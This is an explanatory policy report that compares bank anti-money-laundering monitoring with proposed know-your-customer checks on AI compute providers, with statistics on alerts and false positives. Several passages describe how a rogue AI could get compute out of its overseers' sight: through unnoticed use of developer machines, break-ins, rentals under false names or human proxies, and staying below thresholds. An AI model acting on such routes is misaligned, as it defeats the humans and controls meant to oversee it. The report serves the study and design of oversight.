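# Bank Anti-Money-Laundering Monitoring as Evidence on How Monitoring of AI Computing Power Would Work

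## How do banks monitor transactions, and why compare this with monitoring computing power?

Anti-money-laundering monitoring means checking bank customers and their payments for signs of crime. Money laundering is moving illegally earned money until it appears to have a lawful source. The same rules cover money on its way to terrorists, which often does have a lawful source. No government has the staff to watch every account, so governments require banks to do it and to report suspicious activity to a central office. In the United States, that office is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau that gives investigators access to the reports.

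Some people who work on AI policy want a similar arrangement for computing power, in which companies that rent out large numbers of processors would check who their customers are and report certain uses to the government. One danger they would watch for is a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. This kind of monitoring has very little history. If the two cases are alike in the relevant ways, bank monitoring is the obvious place to look for evidence, because it has existed for more than fifty years and has published figures.

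### One payment through the system

Suppose a small furniture importer in Ohio, with two owners, wants to open a bank account. The bank must first collect the company's name, business address and taxpayer number (a private person also gives a date of birth), the minimum listed in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Because a company's name reveals little about the people behind it, the bank must also identify the beneficial owners, the individuals who own or control the firm, and verify their identity. FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026) cover this duty in detail. Banks used to have to repeat the ownership check whenever the same company opened another account. FinCEN lifted that requirement in February 2026 and in November proposed to write the relief into its rules, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements*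 (2026).

A bank must verify who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. These duties are usually called know-your-customer (KYC) checks. The importer explains that it will pay factories in Vietnam and receive money from furniture shops in the Midwest. The bank can then compare later payments with this explanation.

Banks next score their customers by risk and group similar customers together, and many then adjust the thresholds in their software for each group (Redhead 2021, *The Future of Transaction Monitoring*). An importer with foreign suppliers would probably score as a higher risk than a schoolteacher with one salary and a mortgage. Redhead spent seven years in HSBC's financial-crime team and conducted 63 interviews for the study, which makes it a better guide than the regulations to what large banks do.

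Eighteen months later, $60,000 arrives from a company the importer has never dealt with, and the next day $58,000 leaves for an account in a third country. Both payments go through. At most banks, the monitoring software receives the data only afterwards, in daily, weekly or monthly batches, although a few newer financial-technology firms check in real time and hold a payment while someone reviews it. The software then uses some rules to check for patterns the industry associates with crime, such as a burst of activity in a dormant account or money that travels in a circle, and others to compare the customer's activity with its own past and with its peers. Money that leaves a day after it arrived, for a country the importer never mentioned, could easily match either kind of rule. If it does, the software raises an alert, which staff review before deciding whether to file a report.

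The bank chooses these rules itself. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), the joint body of the US bank regulators, gives some examples, such as a filter for cash transactions of about $3,000 each that add up to $30,000 within 15 days. Managers should be able to explain their thresholds, and someone independent should test whether the system detects what it should. Banks have no set of correct answers to check a threshold against, so they try it slightly higher and slightly lower and look at how the number and quality of alerts change. One specialist told Redhead that configuring the rules can feel like "a shot in the dark", because the authorities give little systematic guidance on what laundering looks like. Banks can also spot suspicious activity without the software. A teller may notice something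 odd, and a grand jury subpoena about a customer should prompt the bank to review the account.

An alert is a long way from an accusation. A house sale or an inheritance can set one off, as FFIEC points out. In the largest banks three levels of staff sort through them:

- Level 1 removes the obvious false alarms, often from an office abroad and with little more than the customer's file and the internet to go on.
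- Level 2 looks for real grounds for concern and may ask the customer or another bank for information.
- Level 3 consists of experienced investigators, many of them from law enforcement, the military or intelligence, who have more sources and usually more time.

In the importer's case, the bank would want to see an invoice. If the company can show that it sold a container of chairs on behalf of another dealer, the bank closes the case. Suppose the company sends nothing convincing.

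An officer or a committee then decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), a confidential report that a bank must file when it suspects that a transaction involves crime. The duty begins at $5,000 for suspected laundering. FFIEC calls the decision "an inherently subjective judgment" and directs examiners to focus more on the bank's process for making such decisions than on any single decision. The bank does not have to establish that a crime took place, because investigating is law enforcement's job. FFIEC recommends that banks record their reasons for not filing, but no rule requires this, according to newer FinCEN guidance relayed in JD Supra's *Suspicious Activity Reports*.

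The bank has 30 calendar days to file a report, or 60 if it cannot name a suspect, counted from when its review concludes that the activity is suspicious rather than from the alert. In urgent cases it must also telephone law enforcement. The bank may not tell the importer about the report, and federal law protects it from civil suits over the filing. These rules do not require the bank to stop the payment, which in the example left weeks ago, or to close the account. Law enforcement agencies sometimes ask a bank to keep an account open. If the odd transfers continue, the bank reviews them and reports again.

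The report goes into FinCEN's database, which took in 4.8 million SARs in fiscal 2025. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, 464 federal, state and local agencies can query the database through a search tool, and some federal agencies have built the data into their own systems. Together they ran more than 63.9 million searches that year. A detective in another state investigating the company that sent the $60,000 may search for its name and find the Ohio importer. This could happen a week after the bank files the report, years later, or never.

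### Reports on size and reports on suspicion

If the importer had deposited $12,000 in cash, the bank would have filed a different form, a currency transaction report (CTR). US banks must file a CTR on cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, whether or not they look suspicious. The bank must add up cash deposits across all its branches if it knows they were made by or for the same customer, and do the same separately for withdrawals. FDIC's *Bank Secrecy Act, Anti-Money Laundering, and Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2025), an examination manual from the US deposit insurer, allows exemptions for government agencies, companies listed on major stock exchanges and certain established businesses that use a lot of cash, though not for car dealers, pawnbrokers or casinos. A bank can still file a SAR on an exempt customer.

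The CTR is a threshold report, triggered by size alone, while the SAR is a suspicion report, which depends on the filer's judgment. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts 2006) explains why the state wanted both. A threshold duty is easy to enforce, because anyone can check afterwards whether the cash exceeded $10,000 and whether the bank filed. But it is also easy to get around, because launderers know the threshold and can practise structuring, which means splitting an activity into parts that each stay below a reporting threshold. On Takáts's account, this weakness led to the SAR, and the authorities deliberately left “suspicion” vague. Launderers cannot plan around a report if they don't know what triggers it, and banks have to keep learning how laundering works because they have no checklist to follow.

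The authorities may not have left this vague on purpose. Perhaps nobody could write down in advance what laundering looks like in a stream of payments. Redhead finds the same gap in the international standards and treats it as an ambiguity that causes trouble in practice, without suggesting that it was deliberate. US law does give banks some tests. A payment counts as suspicious if the bank has reason to suspect that it involves illegal activity or is meant to evade the reporting rules. It also counts if it has no apparent lawful purpose or does not fit the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. The last test depends entirely on what the bank knows about the customer, so two careful banks could look at the importer's $58,000 and decide differently. A missing SAR is therefore harder for an examiner to prove than a missing CTR, because the examiner has to argue that the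 bank should have found the payment suspicious.

### How the rules grew

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 at first required records and cash reports. FinCEN (2026) traces what Congress added later in a proposal to rewrite its program rules. A 1992 law let the Treasury set minimum standards for banks' internal programs: written procedures, a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. SARs followed in 1996. The Patriot Act, passed weeks after the September 11 attacks in 2001, made these programs mandatory, added the identity checks and extended the program rules to more kinds of firm. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 (in force from 1 January 2021) was meant as the first thorough overhaul since 1970. Its drafters complained that the system still relied on individual reports and assumed decades-old technology. The overhaul is unfinished. FinCEN published its proposal in April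 2026, and in September American Banker's *FinCEN's AML overhaul* (2026) was still advertising advice on how to prepare for a final rule.

A similar model spread abroad through the Financial Action Task force, which the G7 governments created in 1989. Its 40 Recommendations call for customer checks, monitoring and reports to a national office. The task force cannot make law, but it evaluates countries against the Recommendations. Redhead found that more than 80 percent of a sample of 24 jurisdictions require firms to report based on suspicion.

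### What compute is, and why a rogue AI would need it

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one multiplication. An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and training adjusts those numbers while the model works through an enormous amount of text, which it takes in small pieces called tokens. A common rule of thumb puts the cost at six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs

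6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A good AI chip might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice. One chip would need about 475 years for the job, and 10,000 would need just over 17 days. That is why developers train large models in data centres with thousands of chips, and why the work is hard to do on small premises.

Running a finished model takes much less computation than training it, roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes. But the total grows with use, so a thousand copies working around the clock need far more hardware than one copy that answers an occasional question.

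A rogue AI that wanted to become more capable could make some improvements with little compute, such as writing itself better tools or adjusting a small part of its parameters. But training a stronger successor takes compute on the scale just described, and so do the many trial runs that normally come before it. To get that compute, the AI could keep using its developer's machines without anyone noticing, break into other people's, or rent capacity under a false name with money it had earned or stolen. It might also find a human willing to rent or buy on its behalf. Compute providers are companies, usually cloud companies, that rent out computing power. Their customer checks apply mainly to renting, so they would do little about an AI that never leaves its developer's data centre.

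### A cloud company in the bank's place

A cloud company has to bill its customers, so it knows who pays, how many chips they use and for how long. The state sees none of this unless somebody reports it. Nearly all of the customers are doing something ordinary, such as hosting a shop's website or training a model to read X-rays. Banks are in much the same position. Both kinds of firm hold the information, earn their living from the customers they would report, and pay for the monitoring, while everyone else benefits when a criminal is caught or a dangerous AI is stopped. Takáts treats this split as the central problem of money-laundering enforcement and extends the analysis to auditors and to firms that must warn buyers about product dangers, and it would extend naturally to cloud companies.

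The comparison is imperfect even at this level. A bank can see a payment's amount, sender and recipient, but has to guess its purpose. A cloud company may see only that 2,000 chips have been busy for nine days. To learn more without reading the customer's data, it would have to infer what the chips are doing, for example training a model, from outside signals such as power draw. This is called workload classification.

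Time is a second difficulty. A suspicion report that reaches the state 30 days after a bank's decision can still help a prosecutor, because the crime has already happened and the records remain. The training run in the example above would have finished in 17 days, so a report on that schedule would arrive after it ended.

Monitoring banks and monitoring computing power also differ in how many misses the state can tolerate. The FFIEC accepts that no bank can detect and report every potentially illicit transaction, and judges banks on their procedures. That standard is sensible for laundering, where each missed case does limited harm. It is much harder to accept for computing power if a single missed customer could be an AI training its own successor.

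The comparison raises three questions. How many of the alarms are false when computers search a mass of innocent activity for something rare? How many cases are opened and crimes stopped because of the reports? Which causes of those results would also be present with compute? The third question is the hardest because the proposed explanations differ. Redhead thinks the poor yield probably comes from asking each bank to find criminal patterns in its own data alone. Takáts blames fines that punish a bank for missing a launderer but never for reporting an honest customer. A law for cloud companies could repeat both mistakes or avoid them. Other causes may be specific to money, which people move for many different lawful reasons, and might not apply to chips.

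## What compute monitoring has been proposed, and what does it take from banking?

In 2023 Microsoft called for know-your-customer checks on companies that rent large amounts of AI computing power. Later that year Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, described how such checks could work in the United States, modeled on the duties of American banks. They worried mainly that Chinese companies could rent American chips that export rules barred them from buying, and that the government had no reliable way of knowing who was about to train a powerful new model.

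### The threshold

Cloud companies bill AI chips by the hour, and a provider can convert the bill into an amount of compute:

FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × operations per second

The 10,000 chips in the earlier training example ran for a little over 17 days, or about 4.2 million chip-hours. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, they performed 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The provider can calculate this total without looking at any of the customer's data, but it must assume a speed because it charges the customer the same for an idle chip as for a busy one.

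Egan and Heim suggest initially setting the threshold at the amount of compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, two leading models of 2023, and having the government revise it regularly. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which a customer with 10,000 chips would reach in about 58 days. The provider would set warnings, for instance at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold (days 29 and 46), so that it could finish its checks in time. If a customer reached the threshold without completing the checks, the provider would cut off access.

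Egan and Heim note that trial runs and corrections can bring the total compute a developer uses to between two and four times what the final training run took. A threshold on rented compute would therefore catch some developers whose final runs are well below it. The developer in the example would exceed the threshold if the whole project used a little over three times as much compute as the final run.

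In Egan and Heim's scheme, the threshold determines which customers the provider examines closely, and crossing it does not by itself produce a report. This differs from the $10,000 cash threshold in banking, which triggers a report on a customer the bank has already identified. Egan and Heim also mention a two-tier version, in which providers could run light checks on everybody and thorough ones only on customers near the threshold. The light checks would be like those in an order President Trump signed in 2021, which told the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify who was opening accounts, as a defence against hackers.

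### Checks, monitoring and reports

The thorough check resembles the one the furniture importer's bank ran. The provider collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, tax number and list of directors, and the home addresses and identity numbers of its key staff and beneficial owners. Egan and Heim use FinCEN's definition of a beneficial owner, which is anyone who has substantial control of the company or holds at least 25 percent of it. The provider checks the answers against government registries. It also asks what the compute is for and, where relevant, who else will rent it from the customer. Egan and Heim expect these requirements to cause little trouble because companies already keep most of this information for their banks.

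They were counting on a new rule to help identify the owners of shell companies, which exist mainly to hide who owns them. From January 2024, the rule was to require companies to report their owners to FinCEN. But in March 2025, FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, which are the ones an evader would probably want to use.

Once the customer has access, the provider would watch for changes. The order may grow beyond what the stated project should need, or a customer who said it would run a finished model may start using its chips in a way that looks like training. The provider would look for these changes using chip-hours, the type of cluster and how the chips are connected, all of which it knows from the order. Egan and Heim concede that a customer's stated purpose is hard to verify. Some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them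 to see the customer's data. Egan and Heim think the signals a provider can still see are good enough to prompt further questions, and they leave finer distinctions to later research.

The provider would then report customers who match a government-defined "high-risk" profile. Egan and Heim suggest the profile could include a place on a sanctions or export-control list, owners or directors with strong ties to a country of concern, internet addresses or large data flows that lead there, funding from an unclear source, or a request for far more compute than the most advanced models need. Only the last criterion concerns what the customer wants to do with the chips.

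That makes the high-risk report rather different from a SAR. A cloud company would mostly compare facts about the customer with a list, rather than judge whether an activity makes sense. This is easier to do and easier for a regulator to audit, but it gives up the advantage Takáts saw in leaving "suspicion" vague. People can plan around a list. For example, a front company with American directors and a plausible American investor would match nothing on this one. If its usage then looked odd, the cloud company would reassess the customer, but odd usage is not among the suggested grounds for a report.

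### What Egan and Heim learned from the banks

Egan and Heim's main lesson from banking history is that a regulator of compute providers should be willing to impose serious fines for deliberate violations from the start, as well as coaching companies that are trying to comply. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply and customers became more evasive. Egan and Heim also suggest paying employees who report violations, which a 2022 law provides for in banking.

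The Bank of Boston case only partly supports this. The fine got banks to file more reports, but the increase doesn't show that the reports were useful.

Egan and Heim acknowledge that a regulator might struggle to tell when a provider had failed to comply, and they only partly solve this problem. Providers understand the technology far better than a new government office would, and no existing agency polices cloud computing in the way that several police money laundering. Egan and Heim propose a new unit in the Commerce Department, with outside experts so that it doesn't depend on the industry for its knowledge, and spot checks on customers. They expect some customers to split large projects into pieces below the threshold, and want providers to share information about this, though antitrust law may make that difficult.

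Proponents would like an international body similar to the Financial Action Task Force, so that customers cannot avoid the checks by moving to a country without them.

### Would it affect only a few customers?

Egan and Heim cite an industry estimate that bank compliance cost $40.7 billion in the United States in 2022. They expect their own scheme to avoid this kind of burden because it would cover so few customers. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, and in 2023 only a handful of models were on that scale. Orders of that size usually go through a provider's sales team, so the provider knows about them in advance. Egan and Heim also expect that most customers would never come near the threshold and a few would pass it immediately, leaving few doubtful cases in between.

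This is a good argument for 2023, but whether it holds later depends on where the threshold is set. Egan and Heim say that the compute used in training was doubling every six to 12 months. At that pace, the largest training runs would use eight to 64 times as much compute after three years, and many more customers would be above a threshold fixed at GPT-4's level. The government could keep the number of customers small by raising the threshold as the largest models use more compute. But better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with less compute, which Egan and Heim give as a reason for lowering the threshold.

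A high threshold is a more serious problem when the customer is a rogue AI. In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine an AI that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power, for example to copy itself. They write that providers should make sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. An AI acting alone might well struggle to produce a director with a home address and a passport, but nobody would ask for one while its use stayed below the threshold. If it rented 500 chips, it would take about 19 months to trigger the first warning and more than three years to reach the threshold of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The scheme is also designed around training and leaves the running of finished models for later work, although an AI that copies itself mostly needs compute for running.

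The light checks on every account would close part of this gap. But they would also cover all the shops and hospitals that rent computing power, so the scheme would no longer affect only a few customers.

### A larger role for the provider

In the 2023 scheme, the provider mainly checks customers and reports some of them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the provider could do much more. Because AI companies largely report on themselves, the paper proposes that compute providers act as intermediaries between those companies and the state, as banks and airlines already do in their own fields. Besides protecting AI models from theft, a provider would take on three roles.

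As a record keeper, a compute provider would store information about its customers and their usage, most of which it already collects for billing. The state would usually see the details only when it had legal grounds to ask, for instance after an accident. Heim and colleagues compare this with the records that financial and telecommunications companies keep for the police.

As a verifier, the provider checks whether a customer's claims are true. Suppose the law requires developers to report any training run above a certain size, and a developer says it has used its chips for several small models. The provider can check whether the usage matches that claim. If it doesn't, the provider can ask for an explanation, as a bank would about a strange payment, and refer the case to the regulator. Heim and colleagues would accept spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for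 riskier ones.

The third role, enforcer, goes furthest beyond banking. In the importer's case, the $58,000 had left weeks before the bank decided whether to file a report. A cloud company can refuse to start a large training run until the customer proves it has notified the government, and can slow or stop one already running.

Heim and colleagues also consider it highly feasible, technically, for a provider to keep records and close a customer's account, and likely feasible to tell large-scale training from other work. In their view, a provider that can't look at a customer's code or data currently has no way to verify what data the customer trained on, or to shut down a particular model because it behaves dangerously, such as an AI that acts like a computer worm. So the provider could cut off a rogue AI's account if somebody identified the account, but it could not yet identify the AI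 by its behaviour.

Their version does cover companies that train AI in their own data centres, which a check on renters would miss. These companies could not escape the rules by calling this internal use. That is important because, as Heim and colleagues point out, the most advanced AI research takes place at the big cloud companies or in close partnership with them. These close ties also create a conflict of interest. Amazon, for example, would be monitoring Anthropic, in which it has invested billions of dollars. Banks face some of the same conflict with their best customers, but they seldom own a share of them.

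### The law in December 2026

Some of these ideas have become US law or come close, almost always to keep American chips out of foreign hands.

The closest policy to Egan and Heim's scheme was part of President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. It would have required cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report when one of them trained a highly capable model. It would not have required reports on American customers. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to put this into effect, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order a year later. No final version appears to have followed.

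Since then the effort has moved to export controls. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs them, has held since 2009 that its authority does not cover cloud services, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy institute IAPS. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that cloud companies have built their compliance systems around that view. A Chinese company could therefore rent access in Malaysia to chips that it could not buy in Shenzhen. IAPS estimates that the chips China is reportedly renting could raise its access to advanced computing power by about 60 percent.

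The Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau clear authority over such rentals. The House passed it on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where senators from both parties had already introduced their own version. In February the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the Senate to act (ARI's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026)), but in mid-November Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reported that still only the House had passed it. Other chip bills have moved faster. In July Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) named three that were headed for the annual defence bill, and this one was not among them. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reported that the Banking Committee's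 chairman agreed on 3 December to attach three export-control bills to the defence package.

If passed, the act would give the Bureau the power to require licences, but it would not directly require cloud companies to check or report anyone. Once licences were required, providers would need to know their customers to determine who needs one. The Senate version covers only customers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea who rent raw infrastructure. IAPS wants to extend it to managed services, where customers can also train models.

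In November the Bureau of Industry and Security acted without the new law, through an interim rule that is already in force. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) puts conditions on the chips instead of on the rental of computing power. Exporters need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. A data centre that takes on such customers later also needs a licence. Data centres must investigate their customers, including indirect owners, so some providers are now legally required to do part of the customer check that banks do.

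This rule's threshold measures how much capacity a data centre provides at one time, while Egan and Heim's is a running total. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, rates a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, 760 chips would take roughly two years to perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule therefore applies to much smaller operations than the 2023 scheme would. It counts linked data centres together, much as a bank adds up cash deposits across its branches. It also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media, so a data centre relying on the exemption has to know what its customer is running.

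Two smaller measures also borrow from banking. Since January 2026, a rule in the Federal Register has required buyers of certain chips licensed for China to run "rigorous" know-your-customer checks to keep unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. Crowell & Moring report that the Bureau has also given chip exporters a list of warning signs, such as a buyer who gives no delivery address. Bank regulators publish similar lists.

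None of this is designed to find a rogue AI. The November rule describes the dangers of hostile states using American chips for weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and other purposes. In the House debate on the Remote Access Security Act, Representative Michael Baumgartner did mention "systems that evade human oversight" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act* (2026)), but as something that foreign adversaries might train. The November rule would not cover an AI that rented chips in Virginia through a company registered in Delaware.

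Three broader AI proposals are also before Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. As publicly described, they focus on the companies that develop AI models. The drafts may place some duty on compute providers, but not as a prominent feature.

The table compares the banking system with Egan and Heim's scheme, and with the two Commerce measures where it mentions them.

| Part of the banking system | Proposed compute counterpart | Match |
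|---|---|---|
| Identity check on every new customer | Thorough check near the compute threshold, with light checks on everyone as an option | Partial |
| Check on beneficial owners | Same check, using FinCEN's definition; the November 2026 rule requires one for some data centres | Close |
| Customer explains what the account is for | Customer explains what the compute is for | Close |
| Software scans payments and raises alerts | Provider monitors chip-hours and type of use, with warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold | Partial |
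| Several levels of staff review alerts | No review process | None |
| Currency transaction report, based on size alone | Report on large training runs by foreign customers (January 2024 proposal, apparently never finished) | Partial |
| Suspicious activity report, based on judgment | Report on customers who match a government "high-risk" profile | Partial |
| Deadline of 30 days for a suspicion report | No deadline | None |
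| Bank may not tell the customer about a report | No such ban | None |
| Law protects the bank from civil suits over a report | No such protection | None |
| FinCEN database that 464 agencies can search | New Commerce Department unit, but no database for investigators | Partial |
| Examinations and fines | Fines, spot checks and rewards for whistleblowers | Close |
| Law against structuring | Providers look for one customer posing as several and share information | Partial |
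| Financial Action Task Force | Similar international body for compute | Close |
| Filing a report does not oblige the bank to stop the payment | Government can order the provider to suspend access | Compute only |

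## How many alerts are false, and what does clearing them cost?

Egan and Heim's scheme has no counterpart to the staff who sort through a bank's alerts. Most of what banks spend on suspicion reports goes to these staff, because monitoring software flags far more innocent customers than guilty ones. The exact ratio is hard to establish because banks, regulators and software companies publish figures that look comparable but count different things, starting with the number of reports.

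### Counting the reports

FinCEN received 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million CTRs in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million and 20.6 million three years earlier. *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), by the accounting firm Forvis Mazars, gives a lower count from FinCEN's data: just over 4.1 million SARs for calendar 2025, 8 percent more than in 2024.

The different 12-month periods don't explain the gap. Federal fiscal year 2025 started and ended three months before calendar year 2025. Because filings were rising, the fiscal-year total should be slightly lower than the calendar-year total, at around 4.0 million, but it is about 700,000 higher.

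Repeat reports are the likely cause. If the Ohio importer's odd transfers continue, its bank files a "continuing" report about every 90 days. Butler (2026) explains in *More SARs, not better ones* that the usual statistics leave these out, although they make up about 15 percent of all filings. Corrected reports add about another 5 percent. Together, they would raise the total from 4.0 million original reports to about 4.8 million.

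FinCEN has published at least one count of repeat reports, contrary to Butler's further claim that all its published figures leave them out. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020), a notice about the paperwork that SARs create, lists 2,335,559 original reports and 416,135 continuing ones for 2019. The 4.8 million very probably includes both kinds, though FinCEN doesn't spell this out. In the notes to its online tool, *Suspicious Activity Report Statistics (SAR Stats)* (2020), it warns only that the tool skips blank fields and that other counting methods may give different totals.

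The larger number better indicates workload, while the smaller number better indicates how many separate suspicions the filers had. Neither is a count of people, because one report can name several people and two banks can report the same person.

In 2019, 12,148 institutions filed at least one SAR, but ten of them filed nearly half the total. Those ten were six banks and four money services businesses, a category that includes check cashers and money transmitters. More than half of the institutions filed fewer than ten SARs each. The national total therefore depends heavily on a few compliance departments, and a policy change at one huge bank can be mistaken for a change in crime.

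### From alert to inquiry

Banks do not send their alerts to FinCEN, so there is no official count of them. The fullest figures come from the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks. Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness*, published in 2018, covers 19 of its members. In 2017 these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 SARs, or one report for every 25 alerts. Some of the banks also recorded whether law enforcement came back to them about a report. At those banks, it did so for a median of 4 percent of SARs. Multiplying the two steps gives

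0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

or 0.16 percent. On this estimate, one alert in 625 led to an inquiry.

The product is rough, partly because the 640,000 SARs include reports on fraud, while the 16 million alerts concern only money laundering, as FinCEN points out in a footnote to its 2020 notice. The share of laundering alerts that became reports must therefore be below 4 percent. Some SARs also start with a teller or a subpoena rather than an alert, and a single SAR can cover several alerts.

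The 4 percent follow-up figure is a median across banks, so a small bank counts as much as one that files 50 times as many reports, and multiplying the figure by a pooled total is not strictly valid. It also leaves out cases where an investigator finds a report in FinCEN's database and never contacts the bank, so it understates how many reports investigators use.

The institute wants lighter rules, and showing that so few alerts lead to any follow-up helps its case. Its figures also varied during 2018. *Testimony of Greg Baer*, given to the Senate that January, said that less than 10 percent of SARs received any follow-up, which is less precise than the 4 percent the institute published later that year. Still, nobody has better numbers for the early steps. To work out how many cases banks examine, FinCEN itself used the institute's finding that banks filed reports on an average of 42 percent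 of the alerts they had turned into cases.

If 640,000 SARs were 42 percent of the cases, the banks opened about 1.5 million cases, and staff dismissed 90 percent of alerts without opening a case.

A much smaller example comes from *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a study of 11 banks and credit unions by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. One of the 11, a community bank with just over $500 million in assets, had about 7,000 alerts in 2018. Its staff investigated 60 and reported nine.

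| Step | 19 large banks, 2017 | One community bank, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | About 16 million | About 7,000 |
| Cases investigated | About 1.5 million (derived) | 60 |
| SARs filed | Over 640,000 | 9 |
| SARs per 1,000 alerts | 40 | 1.3 |

The community bank had about 30 times as many alerts for each report. The share of alerts that turn into reports depends partly on how a bank configures its software, because lower thresholds produce more alerts from the same customers. The difference therefore doesn't necessarily reflect how honest the customers were.

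### What people mean by a false positive

In most of these discussions, a false positive is an alert that the bank closes without filing a report. By this measure, 96 percent of the alerts at the 19 banks were false. The measure is popular because a bank can calculate it from its own files. But it is accurate only if the reviewers are right, and some of the closed alerts must concern launderers whose invoices convinced them.

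Critics of the system are often talking about a different figure, the share of reports that nobody follows up. By coincidence it is also about 96 percent, so the two are easy to confuse. A report that nobody follows up may still describe a real crime, but one that was too small to pursue or that went to a detective with 40 other cases. An investigator may also follow up a report and conclude that the customer did nothing wrong.

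A customer would probably call an alert false if it led to a report on an innocent person. Nobody knows how common such reports are, because the bank only has to suspect a crime, most reports never lead to a trial that could test the suspicion, and the customer cannot contest a report that the bank must keep secret. If the importer really was selling chairs on behalf of another dealer and had merely lost the paperwork, the report would stay in the database and no statistic would record the mistake.

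The best-known figure in the field is that 90 to 95 percent of alerts are false. Furst (2017) credits it to a report by the accounting firm PwC in *End the False Positive Alerts Plague in Anti-Money Laundering (AML) Systems*, a guest post on the website of a company that sells detection software. The post gives no sample, year or definition for the figure, so it is weak evidence for a number that has helped to sell a lot of software.

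The claim is roughly accurate as a description of alerts that banks close. The 19 banks closed about 90 percent of their alerts before opening a case and 96 percent before filing a report, and the community bank closed 99.9 percent. But the claim is not reliable evidence of how many reported customers are innocent. It also doesn't mean that the software flags 90 percent of innocent customers. The share of innocent customers flagged is the false-alarm rate, which can be very low even when nearly every alert is false.

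### Why a good monitor is mostly wrong

Precision, the share of flagged cases that are what the monitor is looking for, depends on three quantities:

precision = πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

The base rate π is the share of all customers who are laundering money. The detection rate s is the share of launderers whom the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of innocent customers whom it flags. The fraction divides the launderers the monitor flags by all the customers it flags.

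Suppose a bank has 100,000 customers and one in 1,000 launders money, so π = 0.1 percent. Its software catches 90 percent of launderers and wrongly flags only 2 percent of innocent customers. There are 100 launderers, of whom the software flags 90. There are also 99,900 innocent customers, and 2 percent of them is 1,998. The software flags 2,088 people in all, and

90 / 2,088 = 4.3 percent

of them are launderers. Most people would call this software good, yet about 96 percent of its alerts are false, simply because there are so many innocent customers for it to be wrong about.

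Changing one quantity at a time shows which of them matter.

| Case | Customers flagged | Launderers among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2,088 | 90 | 4.3% |
| Detection rate rises to 100% | 2,098 | 100 | 4.8% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 1% | 1,089 | 90 | 8.3% |
| False-alarm rate falls to 0.1% | 190 | 90 | 47% |
| Base rate is 1% | 2,880 | 900 | 31% |
| Base rate is 0.01% | 2,009 | 9 | 0.4% |

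Catching every launderer would hardly raise the share of alerts that are correct, while cutting false alarms would raise it a lot. For half of the alerts to be correct, though, the bank would have to flag only about one innocent customer in 1,000. If launderers are ten times rarer, the share of correct alerts falls almost tenfold. This effect of rarity is the main worry for anyone who wants to search computing workloads for a rogue AI.

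The reason is easier to see with odds. Before the software screens a customer, the odds that the customer is a launderer are 1 to 999. A flag multiplies those odds by s/f, in this case 45. That is strong evidence, but it raises the odds to only 45 to 999, or about 1 to 22.

This is also the best argument for having staff review the alerts. Suppose a reviewer recognises 90 percent of the flagged launderers and wrongly suspects 5 percent of the flagged innocents. Then 81 launderers and about 100 innocent customers remain flagged, and precision rises from 4 percent to 45 percent, but the bank misses 19 launderers instead of 10. The improvement depends on the reviewer learning something the software didn't know, such as whether the importer has an invoice. A reviewer who only looks at the same payments will tend to make the same mistakes as the software.

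The 4 percent in this example matches the share of alerts that became SARs at the 19 banks, but this does not show that their software catches 90 percent of launderers. Software that caught 45 percent of launderers and flagged 1 percent of innocent customers would have the same precision, yet it would miss more than half of the launderers. A bank cannot tell how many crimes it misses by counting false alerts, and no bank knows its own base rate.

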